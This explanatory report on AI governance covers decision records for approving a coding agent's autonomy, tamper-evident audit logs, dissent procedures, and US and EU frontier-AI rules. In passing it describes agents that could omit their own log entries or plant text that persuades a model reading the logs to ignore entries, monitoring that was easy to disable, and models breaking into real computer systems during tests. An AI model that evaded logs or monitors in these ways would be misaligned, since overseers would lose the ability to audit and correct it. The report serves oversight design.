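Brandes would add to the record what the decision does not establish and where someone can challenge it. Stating the limits matters because people read status words such as "approved" too broadly. If the council approves the agent for one part of the shop, a sales team may well tell customers that the company has found it safe.

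When an approval expires, whoever renews it needs to know what the agent is for. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it. The paper therefore proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, and an expiry date. It cites a survey in which only one organisation in five had a process for retiring agents, but it calls the survey rough, and the survey was done for a vendor of control tools.

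The council should finish the record before the change takes effect. A record written a month later may be accurate, but Brandes notes that readers can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. American courts similarly judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. Objections also need to be in writing beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an objection logged afterwards shows only that the council heard it, not that it could have changed anything.

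### When the reasons stop holding

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a good rule for the last field. When OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it must document why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The justification draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and any from outside experts.

The rule requires the writer to state assumptions. "The agent is safe enough as long as an engineer can undo any release within ten minutes" is much easier to check six months later than "The agent is safe enough." If the company then lets the agent email customers, readers of the record can see that the assumption no longer holds, because nobody can undo an email.

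OpenAI gives three examples of developments that could undermine its case for a model: further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI would then reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate. The examples are sensible, but "materially" leaves much to the judgement of people who may not want to reconsider the case. The framework also doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing its justifications, so outsiders can't see how specific the conditions are.

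NIST had trouble with similar wording. Government agencies had to renew a system's security approval after a "significant change", and NIST let them decide what that meant. OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F*, an archive of 2009 comments on a draft, includes a complaint that many had concluded no change was ever significant. The commenter also objected to the draft's examples, because they looked routine and agencies might delay valuable upgrades to avoid a new review. A council could cause the same problem if every model update reopens an approval, since the product team may keep an old model with known security flaws. A quick second review that repeats the original tests and compares the results with the record would probably help more than shortening the list of events that reopen an approval.

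### Software records and written dissent

Software teams already have a format for decision records. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), the programmer Michael Nygard proposed text files called architecture decision records. Each has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, in one or two pages. Nygard worried that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling decision can only accept or change it blindly, and either may be a mistake.

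*Architecture Decision Record* (2026) recommends that a record include the serious alternatives, how confident the team was, and any changes that should make it reconsider. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Records that contain errors can also be kept and marked. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) concerns a supposed September change to OpenAI's framework. The archive later found that its own software had produced the difference, so it withdrew the entry but left it online with an explanation.

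A council can't use the format unchanged. Brandes notes that it has no place for the authority behind a decision, its limits or a way to challenge it. A software team can do without these when revisiting its own choices, but a council's decision binds people who didn't help make it. *Lore* (2026) adds that the files go out of date as the code changes and miss smaller decisions, such as how one function handles errors.

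There is little evidence on how much such records help. Nygard reported good feedback from six to ten developers after a few months. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) identified only one controlled study of whether documenting reasons improved performance.

Regulators have more experience with dissent. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who helps to write or review a document can file a "non-concurrence". The form has sections for the employee's objection, their immediate supervisor's views, and the agency's official position and its reasons. It stays attached to the document during approval, and the approver signs to confirm that they reviewed the objection first. The dissenter's name also appears among the sign-offs on the document itself, marked as a non-concurrence, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*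 explains.

The dissent process is useful because someone has to answer the objection. If the record said only "four to one", the decider would know that a colleague disagreed, but not whether anyone had dealt with the problem. The process also allows for urgent work, since the NRC (2020) has a procedure for signing a document before the dissent process closes.

The FDA's rule for significant decisions, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a file containing the basis for the decision, the recommendations of individual employees, and minutes. The file must also show significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Any employee who worked on the matter may add a signed memo. Nobody may alter or remove a finished document, so corrections go in a new one.

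### A record for the coding agent

Suppose the council considers the product team's request in March and grants part of it. This is the complete record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | Record 27. Approved in part on 2 March; takes effect on 4 March. |
| System | Coding agent 3.2, with the vendor's model of 14 January and permission list 12. |
| Request | The head of product asks us to let the agent release all code without an engineer confirming each release. |
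| Decision | The agent may release changes to product and search pages without confirmation. All other code still needs it. |
| Evidence seen | The assessor replayed 400 past changes, 25 of them with known faults. Automated checks caught 22 of the 25. |
| Evidence missing | We have no tests of several changes released close together. |
| Options considered | Keep confirmation (slow); confirm in batches of fifty (engineers would skim); grant the full request (a payment fault could cost too much). |
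| Votes | Four for, one against. The head of security did not veto. |
| Dissent | Head of customer support: "Two changes that each work could mislead customers when combined. I would keep confirmation until we have tested sequences." |
| Answer to dissent | Condition 1 limits how many changes can combine, and we can restore a faulty page within ten minutes. |
| Interests declared | The engineering director manages the people whose time this would save. The chair let her vote. |
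| Reasons | Finished work waits nine hours on average for confirmation. Faults on these pages are easy to undo. |
| Condition 1 | After five unconfirmed releases, the agent stops until an engineer has checked all five. |
| Condition 2 | The release system restores the previous version if more than 1% of page requests fail. |
| Expiry | 30 September, unless the council renews the approval. |
| Reopening events | A new model, tool or permission; a failed restore; two faults in a month that reach customers. The engineering team leader watches for these. |
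| Not established | That the agent is safe for payments, customer accounts or any other code. |
| Challenges | Staff can write to the chair. The head of product can appeal to the board of directors with new evidence. |
| Signed | The chair, 2 March. |

In the early hours of 7 September, the agent releases two changes to the product pages, one to how they count remaining stock and one to when they refresh the count. Each change works alone, but together they make the pages show sold-out goods as available. By morning, 310 customers have paid for goods the company can't supply.

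An internal auditor first checks the model version. The audit log shows that the vendor's new model has been running since 11 August, but the council approved the January version. The decision should have been reopened when the model changed, and the engineering team leader missed this. That is a failure even if the new model didn't cause the fault. If the company has kept the January version, the auditor can give it the same two tasks. If it repeatedly makes the same mistake, the new model probably wasn't the cause.

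The pages were within the approved range, and the company met both conditions. The agent had made only two releases, so it had not reached the limit of five. The pages showed the wrong stock but loaded normally, so the release system did not restore them.

The head of customer support had warned of almost exactly this. The council's answer was only partly right, because an engineer did restore the pages in eight minutes, but that did not fix the 310 orders. The auditor can therefore see that the council mistakenly treated restoring a page as undoing the harm. The auditor may also question the engineering director's vote, because without it the request would have had only three of the four votes it needed.

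None of this proves the council should have refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues say reviewers should judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether the people who made it disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. Otherwise people learn to avoid any decision that might turn out badly, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. By that standard, the council did fairly well in March and the company did badly in August. The council must now decide again and document its decision in a new record that supersedes number 27. This time it can ask for tests of sequences.

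### Objections to detailed records

A decision record can help a company in court, but only if the company decided carefully. Without a record, emails and witnesses would remain, and the company would have to reconstruct its reasons years later, when they are likely to look invented. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record helps a company defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, though not a decision to ignore a warning without giving a reason. The FDA's ban on intemperate remarks and undocumented charges in the file also helps to avoid needless trouble. A company's lawyers may still prefer that it write down as little as possible, because the record could be damaging evidence if the council overrides a warning and somebody is hurt. A careless company may well be safer in court with no records, which is a reason not to leave the choice to companies.

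The worry about candour is better supported. In an internal NRC survey, 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after filing formal objections, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but a junior engineer who hears that figure will hesitate to object. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping.

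One remedy is to record positions and reasons but not the conversation, so members can try out a bad idea without seeing it quoted later. Another is to limit who learns the dissenter's name. The NRC lets dissenters choose whether their form becomes public. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give challengers' names only to an independent supervisor. The public would learn whether anyone had challenged the decision and who owned the decision. In a council of five, colleagues will know who dissented anyway, so the company still has to protect that person's pay and chances of promotion.

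Form-filling is harder to prevent, because software can check whether a field is empty but not whether anyone thought about the answer. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records. The standard format check caught every missing required section but no other defects. It accepted a record with no content in its claim, rule, scope, limits or route of challenge. Of 25 real statements that online platforms had filed to explain restrictions on content or accounts, 18 had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding.

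Software architects in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reported using AI to write decision records, but insisted that the reasons needed human judgement. That division seems right, since a model can safely copy in version numbers but can also write a plausible reason that no council member had. The council can test a record by giving it to someone who missed the meeting and asking what the agent may do and when the permission ends. If they can't answer, the chair rewrites it. Writing the record can also improve the decision by revealing disagreements that people had not noticed. Of the 58 people in Chappidi and colleagues' survey who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive, though these were their own impressions.

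Some records contain real secrets, such as how to get round a filter. The company can handle this with levels of access:

- Council members, the assessor, auditors and overseers can read everything.
- Engineers who run the system can read the decision, conditions, expiry date and reopening events, since they can't follow a condition they have never seen.
- The public, where the company owes it an account, gets a summary.

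Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a stated reason and period for anything missing from the summary. They would let a company classify a record's content but never its existence.

The council should record refusals in the same detail as approvals. Some software teams already do, and a University of Queensland template for architecture decisions includes "rejected" among the possible statuses. Without these records, an auditor can't tell whether the council ever refuses anything, and a proposer can bring back the same request after the council's membership changes. The records also help proposers. If the council had turned down the whole request in March because nobody had tested sequences of changes, a new head of product could read the reason in August and run those tests before asking again.

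## Protecting the record from alteration and omission

Record 27, the council's decision on the coding agent, helps the auditor in September only if it has not changed since the chair signed it in March. By then several people may wish it were different. The chair might want to soften the warning from the head of customer support, and the engineering team leader might wish nobody had asked him to watch for new models. A record can go wrong in four ways, which need different protections.

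| Failure | How it could happen | What protects against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a record later | The chair rewrites the dissent in September | Hashes, if someone outside the council holds the latest one |
| Someone deletes a record | An administrator removes record 27 | Copies on separate systems or on media that nobody can overwrite; hashes reveal the loss but can't restore the text |
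| Readers see different versions | The auditor gets the original and the directors get a kinder one | Readers compare the hashes they received |
| Nobody records the decision | A manager approves a change in the corridor | A release system that refuses changes without a recorded approval |

Hashes make a log tamper-evident, which means that people can detect an alteration, though they can't necessarily prevent it.

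### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprints that the coding agent's release system compares are cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the auditor notes the hash of record 27 in March and gets a different hash in September, the file has changed.

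Separate hashes don't protect the collection as a whole. Someone could remove a record together with its hash, and the remaining records would look fine. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

- link 1 = hash(record 1)
- link 2 = hash(link 1 + record 2)
- link 3 = hash(link 2 + record 3)

Here "+" means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing or removing record 2 changes link 2, which in turn changes link 3 and every later link. Someone who keeps only the newest link can detect a change anywhere before it.

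Checking takes a long time, however. To confirm that an old record belongs to the chain, the auditor has to recompute every later link, which requires all the later records or at least their hashes. This is easy with eight council decisions, but not with an audit log where an agent adds thousands of entries a day.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes the same check much shorter. The best working model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects web browsing. A browser recognizes a bank's real website by a certificate that a certification authority has issued to the site. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person can pose as the bank. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify append-only logs of certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, so that the bank can notice a certificate it never requested. They note that the mechanism would work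 for any kind of data.

Suppose the council's log contains eight decisions, records 21 to 28. The software builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. It hashes each record separately, which gives eight hashes, A to H. Record 27 gives G.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives AB, CD, EF and GH.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives ABCD and EFGH.
4. It hashes these two together to get a single hash, the root.

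The root depends on all eight records. Before hashing, Certificate Transparency also puts one marker in front of each record and a different one in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

The auditor has record 27 and the root, and wants to know whether the record is in the log. She also needs the hashes H, EF and ABCD. She hashes the record to get G, combines G with H to get GH, combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and combines ABCD with EFGH. If the result matches the root, the log contains record 27 exactly as she has it. She can check this inclusion proof without reading any of the other seven records.

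Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight records (2³), and twenty for 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes. With a hash chain, checking the oldest of a million entries would take about a million steps.

The auditor can also check that the log has only grown, using a consistency proof. Suppose she kept the root from February, when the log held only records 21 to 26. That root was the hash of ABCD and EF. To connect it to today's root, she needs ABCD, EF and GH:

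1. She combines ABCD with EF, which should give February's root.
2. She combines EF with GH, and then ABCD with the result, which should give today's root.

If both roots match, the first six records are unchanged and the council has only added records after them. If somebody had altered record 24 since February, nobody could realistically find a set of hashes that matched both roots. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

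### Who holds the root

These proofs are only as reliable as the root the auditor compares them with. Anyone who controls the records can alter one, rebuild the tree in seconds and produce a new root that every new proof will match. If the council keeps the only copy of its root, it can change past records undetected. Someone outside the council therefore has to hold the latest root and note when it arrived. The internal auditor could do this, or an outside firm could if people worry that senior managers might pressure the auditor. The root is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the decisions, so secrecy isn't a good reason to withhold it.

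The council also has to hand over the root promptly, because nobody can detect an alteration made before then. Certificate Transparency has a similar gap. A log's operator promises to add each certificate within a set time and may show readers a root up to that old. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can therefore be in use for twice the set time before anyone can audit it. If the council's log followed the same rules with a one-day limit, a bad approval could go unseen for two days, enough time for the coding agent to release a lot of code.

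A dishonest log operator can also keep two trees, and give one root to the auditor and another to the directors. Each would receive valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could catch the deception by comparing roots, known as "gossip", but the specification doesn't define a method. Gossip is hard to arrange among millions of browsers, but a council has few readers, so the auditor can phone the board's secretary and read out the latest root. If the operator signs the roots, as in Certificate Transparency, a reader who finds two conflicting ones has evidence that the operator can't deny.

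A council that makes thirty decisions a year may not need a tree. The chair could email each signed record to the auditor and the board's secretary on the day of the decision. Both would then have the full text, which also protects against deletion. Trees are more useful for audit logs with millions of entries, or when the outside holder isn't allowed to read the records.

### Rules for protecting logs

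NIST's control AU-9 covers more ordinary protections. An organisation has to protect its audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert named people if it detects any of these, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AU-9*. The full catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, offers stricter additions. An organisation can:

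- write logs to media that allow writing only once, such as a recordable CD (a USB drive with a write-protect switch doesn't count);
- store logs on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who takes over the audited system doesn't also get its logs;
- sign hashes of the logs, so that anyone with the public key can check them;
- let only some administrators manage logging, and give others read-only access;
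- require dual authorisation to move or delete logs.

NIST limits administrators' access to logs because the people a log covers could switch it off or edit it. Write-once media would stop the chair from rewriting the March dissent in place, but she could still produce a second disc and claim it was the original. This is another reason for someone else to hold the root.

### Tying approval to action

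None of this helps if nobody enters a decision in the log. Certificate Transparency proposes that browsers eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which gives certification authorities a strong reason to log every certificate. A company can do the same with a release system that blocks any change without a signed approval for that exact version.

The chair signs an approval with a private key that only she should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that key and to that exact text. NIST's control AU-10, "Non-repudiation", calls for this kind of evidence so that people can't plausibly deny having approved something. One addition to AU-10 has the organisation check, just before a release, that the reviewer's identity is still bound to the content, which detects changes made after the review. The signature shows only that someone used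 the chair's key, so if her assistant knows the password, it is weak evidence that she gave the approval herself.

The coding agent's release system compares the hash of each change with the hash in its approval. That hash should cover the agent's system prompt, permission list and model version as well as its code. With signatures and a Merkle tree, the system can add three checks before each release:

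1. It checks the chair's signature on the approval.
2. It uses an inclusion proof to check that the approval is in the log, under a root that the auditor also holds.
3. It searches the newer entries for a decision that withdraws or replaces the approval, and checks the expiry date.

The third check, whether a record is still in force, is easy to forget. An inclusion proof for record 27 can show only that the record is in the log.

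A build system turns the code that engineers review into the package that runs, and someone could tamper with the package on the way. Software provenance systems address this risk. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets increasingly strict standards for how a build system produces a package and a signed statement of its origin. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a list of steps and who may carry out each one. Each step then produces a signed record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs, so a package that someone swapped between testing and release won't match. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 included using frameworks such as SLSA, requiring provenance data for software packages, and allowing only approved software to run on staff devices.

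A model that runs on a vendor's servers is harder to check. The software company doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash them and has to trust the vendor's version label. If the vendor had changed the model in August without changing the label, the release system would not have detected the change. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its completed safety goals, describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect attackers who modify a model after training. During this work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (the text going into and out of its models), which revealed one rare, harmless fault. A similar check for customers would let the software company confirm which model it was using, but Anthropic hasn't announced one.

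### Anthropic's plan for central logs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development. AI would analyse the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and for training that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.

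In late November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap still listed this goal as open, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The wording and the date were the same as in May. None of the twelve updates listed from April to October mentions the goal, but Anthropic may have made progress without announcing it, since the updates mostly cover goals that it has finished or changed. The date matters because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have the logs in place by then.

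Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The monitoring had previously missed evaluations, where the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the August Risk Report, the monitoring did not cover all use of agents and was simple to disable.

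Anthropic used automated monitors to find flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the models kept training in those environments for longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A council could keep dismissed warnings in the log, with the name of the person who dismissed each one, so that an auditor can later check a sample.

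An agent should not log its own actions, because it could leave things out by mistake or on purpose. The software that carries out the agent's requests should log them instead, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The people who run the agents should not administer the logs. Claude writes most of Anthropic's production code, so it may also write the code that produces the logs. Changes to that code therefore need especially careful review.

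An agent that can't alter a log may still influence whoever reads it. If the reader is another model, the agent could include text in its requests that persuades that model to ignore what follows. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, developers should carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Its public roadmap doesn't specify who will be able to write to the central logs or whether anyone outside the company will hold a root.

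Logs need a separate alert for missing entries. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters and their logging were both off for contractors' chats, a Merkle tree would only have preserved an empty log. Comparing the number of chats with the number of filter results each day would probably have exposed the problem within a day or two.

Outsiders may also want to check the logs. Anthropic has claimed that its normal safeguards would have prevented three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nobody outside the company can evaluate this claim while Anthropic withholds the logs. Depositing a root with an outsider would not oblige Anthropic to release the logs, but if it released them a year later, readers could check that they had not changed since the deposit.

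### What an intact record can't prove

If every proof for record 27 works, the auditor knows that the council recorded a test in which automated checks caught 22 of 25 faults. She doesn't know whether the 25 faults were typical or whether the assessor quietly left out the hard ones, because a hash can be valid even if the test was bad. To find out, she would need to repeat the test or give the evidence to somebody who can judge it, so the log should include the test data or at least a hash of it.

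The auditor also can't tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The council wrote that finished work waited nine hours for confirmation, but four members may have voted yes because the chief executive had already promised customers faster updates. Their signatures would be valid either way. She might learn this from emails sent that week or from the member who voted no, but only if she asks.

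No log can rule out an unrecorded conversation. The release system helps with approvals, because a private agreement won't release any code until someone puts it in writing. By then, though, the formal vote may only confirm what the members have already settled. The release system has no effect on decisions that don't need a release. If the assessor and the head of product privately agree not to test several changes together, no software will require them to record it. The auditor may later notice that an obvious test is missing, and then she has to ask people why.

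## What laws and outside assessors require

An internal auditor has her employer's authority to ask why a test is missing, but outsiders need a law or an agreement before anyone has to answer them. The EU's rules and the American state laws on advanced AI mostly require a large developer to have a procedure for managing severe risks, publish at least a summary of it, and follow it. None of them specifies who must approve a capability change.

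These duties apply to companies that develop the most capable models. In the coding-agent example, the vendor would have these duties, while the software company's council would remain voluntary.

### The EU Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Its Safety and Security chapter covers approval.

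Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't have to show this another way. From 2 August 2026 the European Commission could fine providers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

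The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. It presumes that a signatory has done this properly if it assigns them roughly as follows:

| Responsibility | The work | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
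| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the overseers whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

This resembles the three lines model of internal audit and gives ownership of a risk to the people most likely to want the change. If the Code applied to the software company, the head of product would own the risk of letting the agent release code unchecked, which is reasonable because she can change the product. But the Code doesn't specify which of the four makes the final decision, so a company could let her approve her own request as long as other people monitored her. The Code does expect the monitoring executive not to run a research team as well.

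The Code is clearer about the decision itself. A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release, and then reassess the risks. The signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" in advance and has to justify them. The EU's AI Office can question the criteria, but lenient criteria make the test easier to pass.

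Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they looked early enough and found none.

Of the Code's rules, those on documentation come closest to requiring a decision record. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. They must keep documents about a model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market, and documents about serious incidents for at least five years. The ten-year rule is awkward to apply to a model that staff use for years but the company never sells, because the period starts when the model goes on the market. The Code also doesn't require signatories to record votes or dissent, so a company could comply and still have no record of a warning from its own head of customer support.

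OpenAI has made its Irish company responsible for following the Code and a separate American company responsible for following California's law. At least every 12 months, OpenAI assesses whether its Frontier Governance Framework is still adequate. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it writes a plan to correct this. Its legal department oversees updates to the framework and would also defend the company if it broke the framework's rules.

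### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Some observers worry that companies will stay just below these thresholds, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

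A large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. Two of the topics it must cover concern internal approval:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally;
- what internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework.

SB 53 does not specify who must do the review or what result should stop a model. A framework under which the chief executive reads a two-page summary and then decides would probably satisfy the law, if the developer follows that process. The law's reference to extensive internal use is still valuable, because most earlier legal duties applied only when a developer released a model.

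The company must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons. It must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule is much narrower than the Code's retention rule because it covers only redacted information, so it doesn't apply to reasons the company never wrote down.

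California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty may also give companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a promise of "appropriate internal review" is much harder to break than a promise to require four votes out of five.

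SB 53 is also weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's brief, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It would also have required a way to shut models down completely, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

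Newsom has since moved towards both ideas. On 18 November 2026 he released an expert panel's recommendations, which would let state officials order an emergency shutdown and require independent auditors to test models. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The legislature would still have to pass these proposals.

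California also sued OpenAI that week over cyberattacks by its agents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI's records of who approved what could become evidence on whether the company puts growth above safety.

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled partly on California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, and lets them choose who makes the decisions. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up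 to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028, which the other two do not. An auditor could find a skipped review that no whistleblower had mentioned. But the first audit is more than a year away, and an audit against a vague framework will find little.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force.

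It could still change practice at companies whose frameworks give directors little to do. A board committee that hears from an external auditor doesn't have to rely solely on management for information. OpenAI already had such a committee, with the power to halt releases under the company's agreements with two attorneys general. At the other companies, the effect will depend on whether the committee can stop anything and who chooses the auditor.

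An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, possibly by the end of 2026, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. California's panel wants the state to set the baseline standards instead, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

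### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside a developer for weeks or months but belongs to another organisation. In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded assessors, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

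The outside assessors are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. Each has different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in some detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. thezvi quotes further terms from Apollo and OpenAI.

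| Assessor and subject | What it may see | Whom it may interview | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; it can ask for others | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
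| METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | Not stated | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | A report on released models only, after redactions |
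| Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals and training runs | Not stated | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

The rules on interviews are the most restrictive. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules would probably make an engineer hesitate to report that her manager ignored a test result. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

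Under the publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls its report's conclusions and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which is a serious gap because the public has almost no other way to learn about internal deployment. But the Safety and Security Committee receives the full version, so it will get at least one account of an internal model that management has not edited. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee.

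Transluce's work starts in early December and lasts six weeks. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. By contrast, thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### The dispute over access

Most critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Access to messages matters for a review of approvals because the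 doubts people had before a launch are more likely to be in their messages than in the final report.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors investigate. It points out that METR had proposed a broader study than OpenAI accepted, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

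Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for reasons involving improper sharing of information during outside safety work. They may have a grievance, but they also know how such work runs in practice. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they are likely to make employees more careful when talking to the new assessors.

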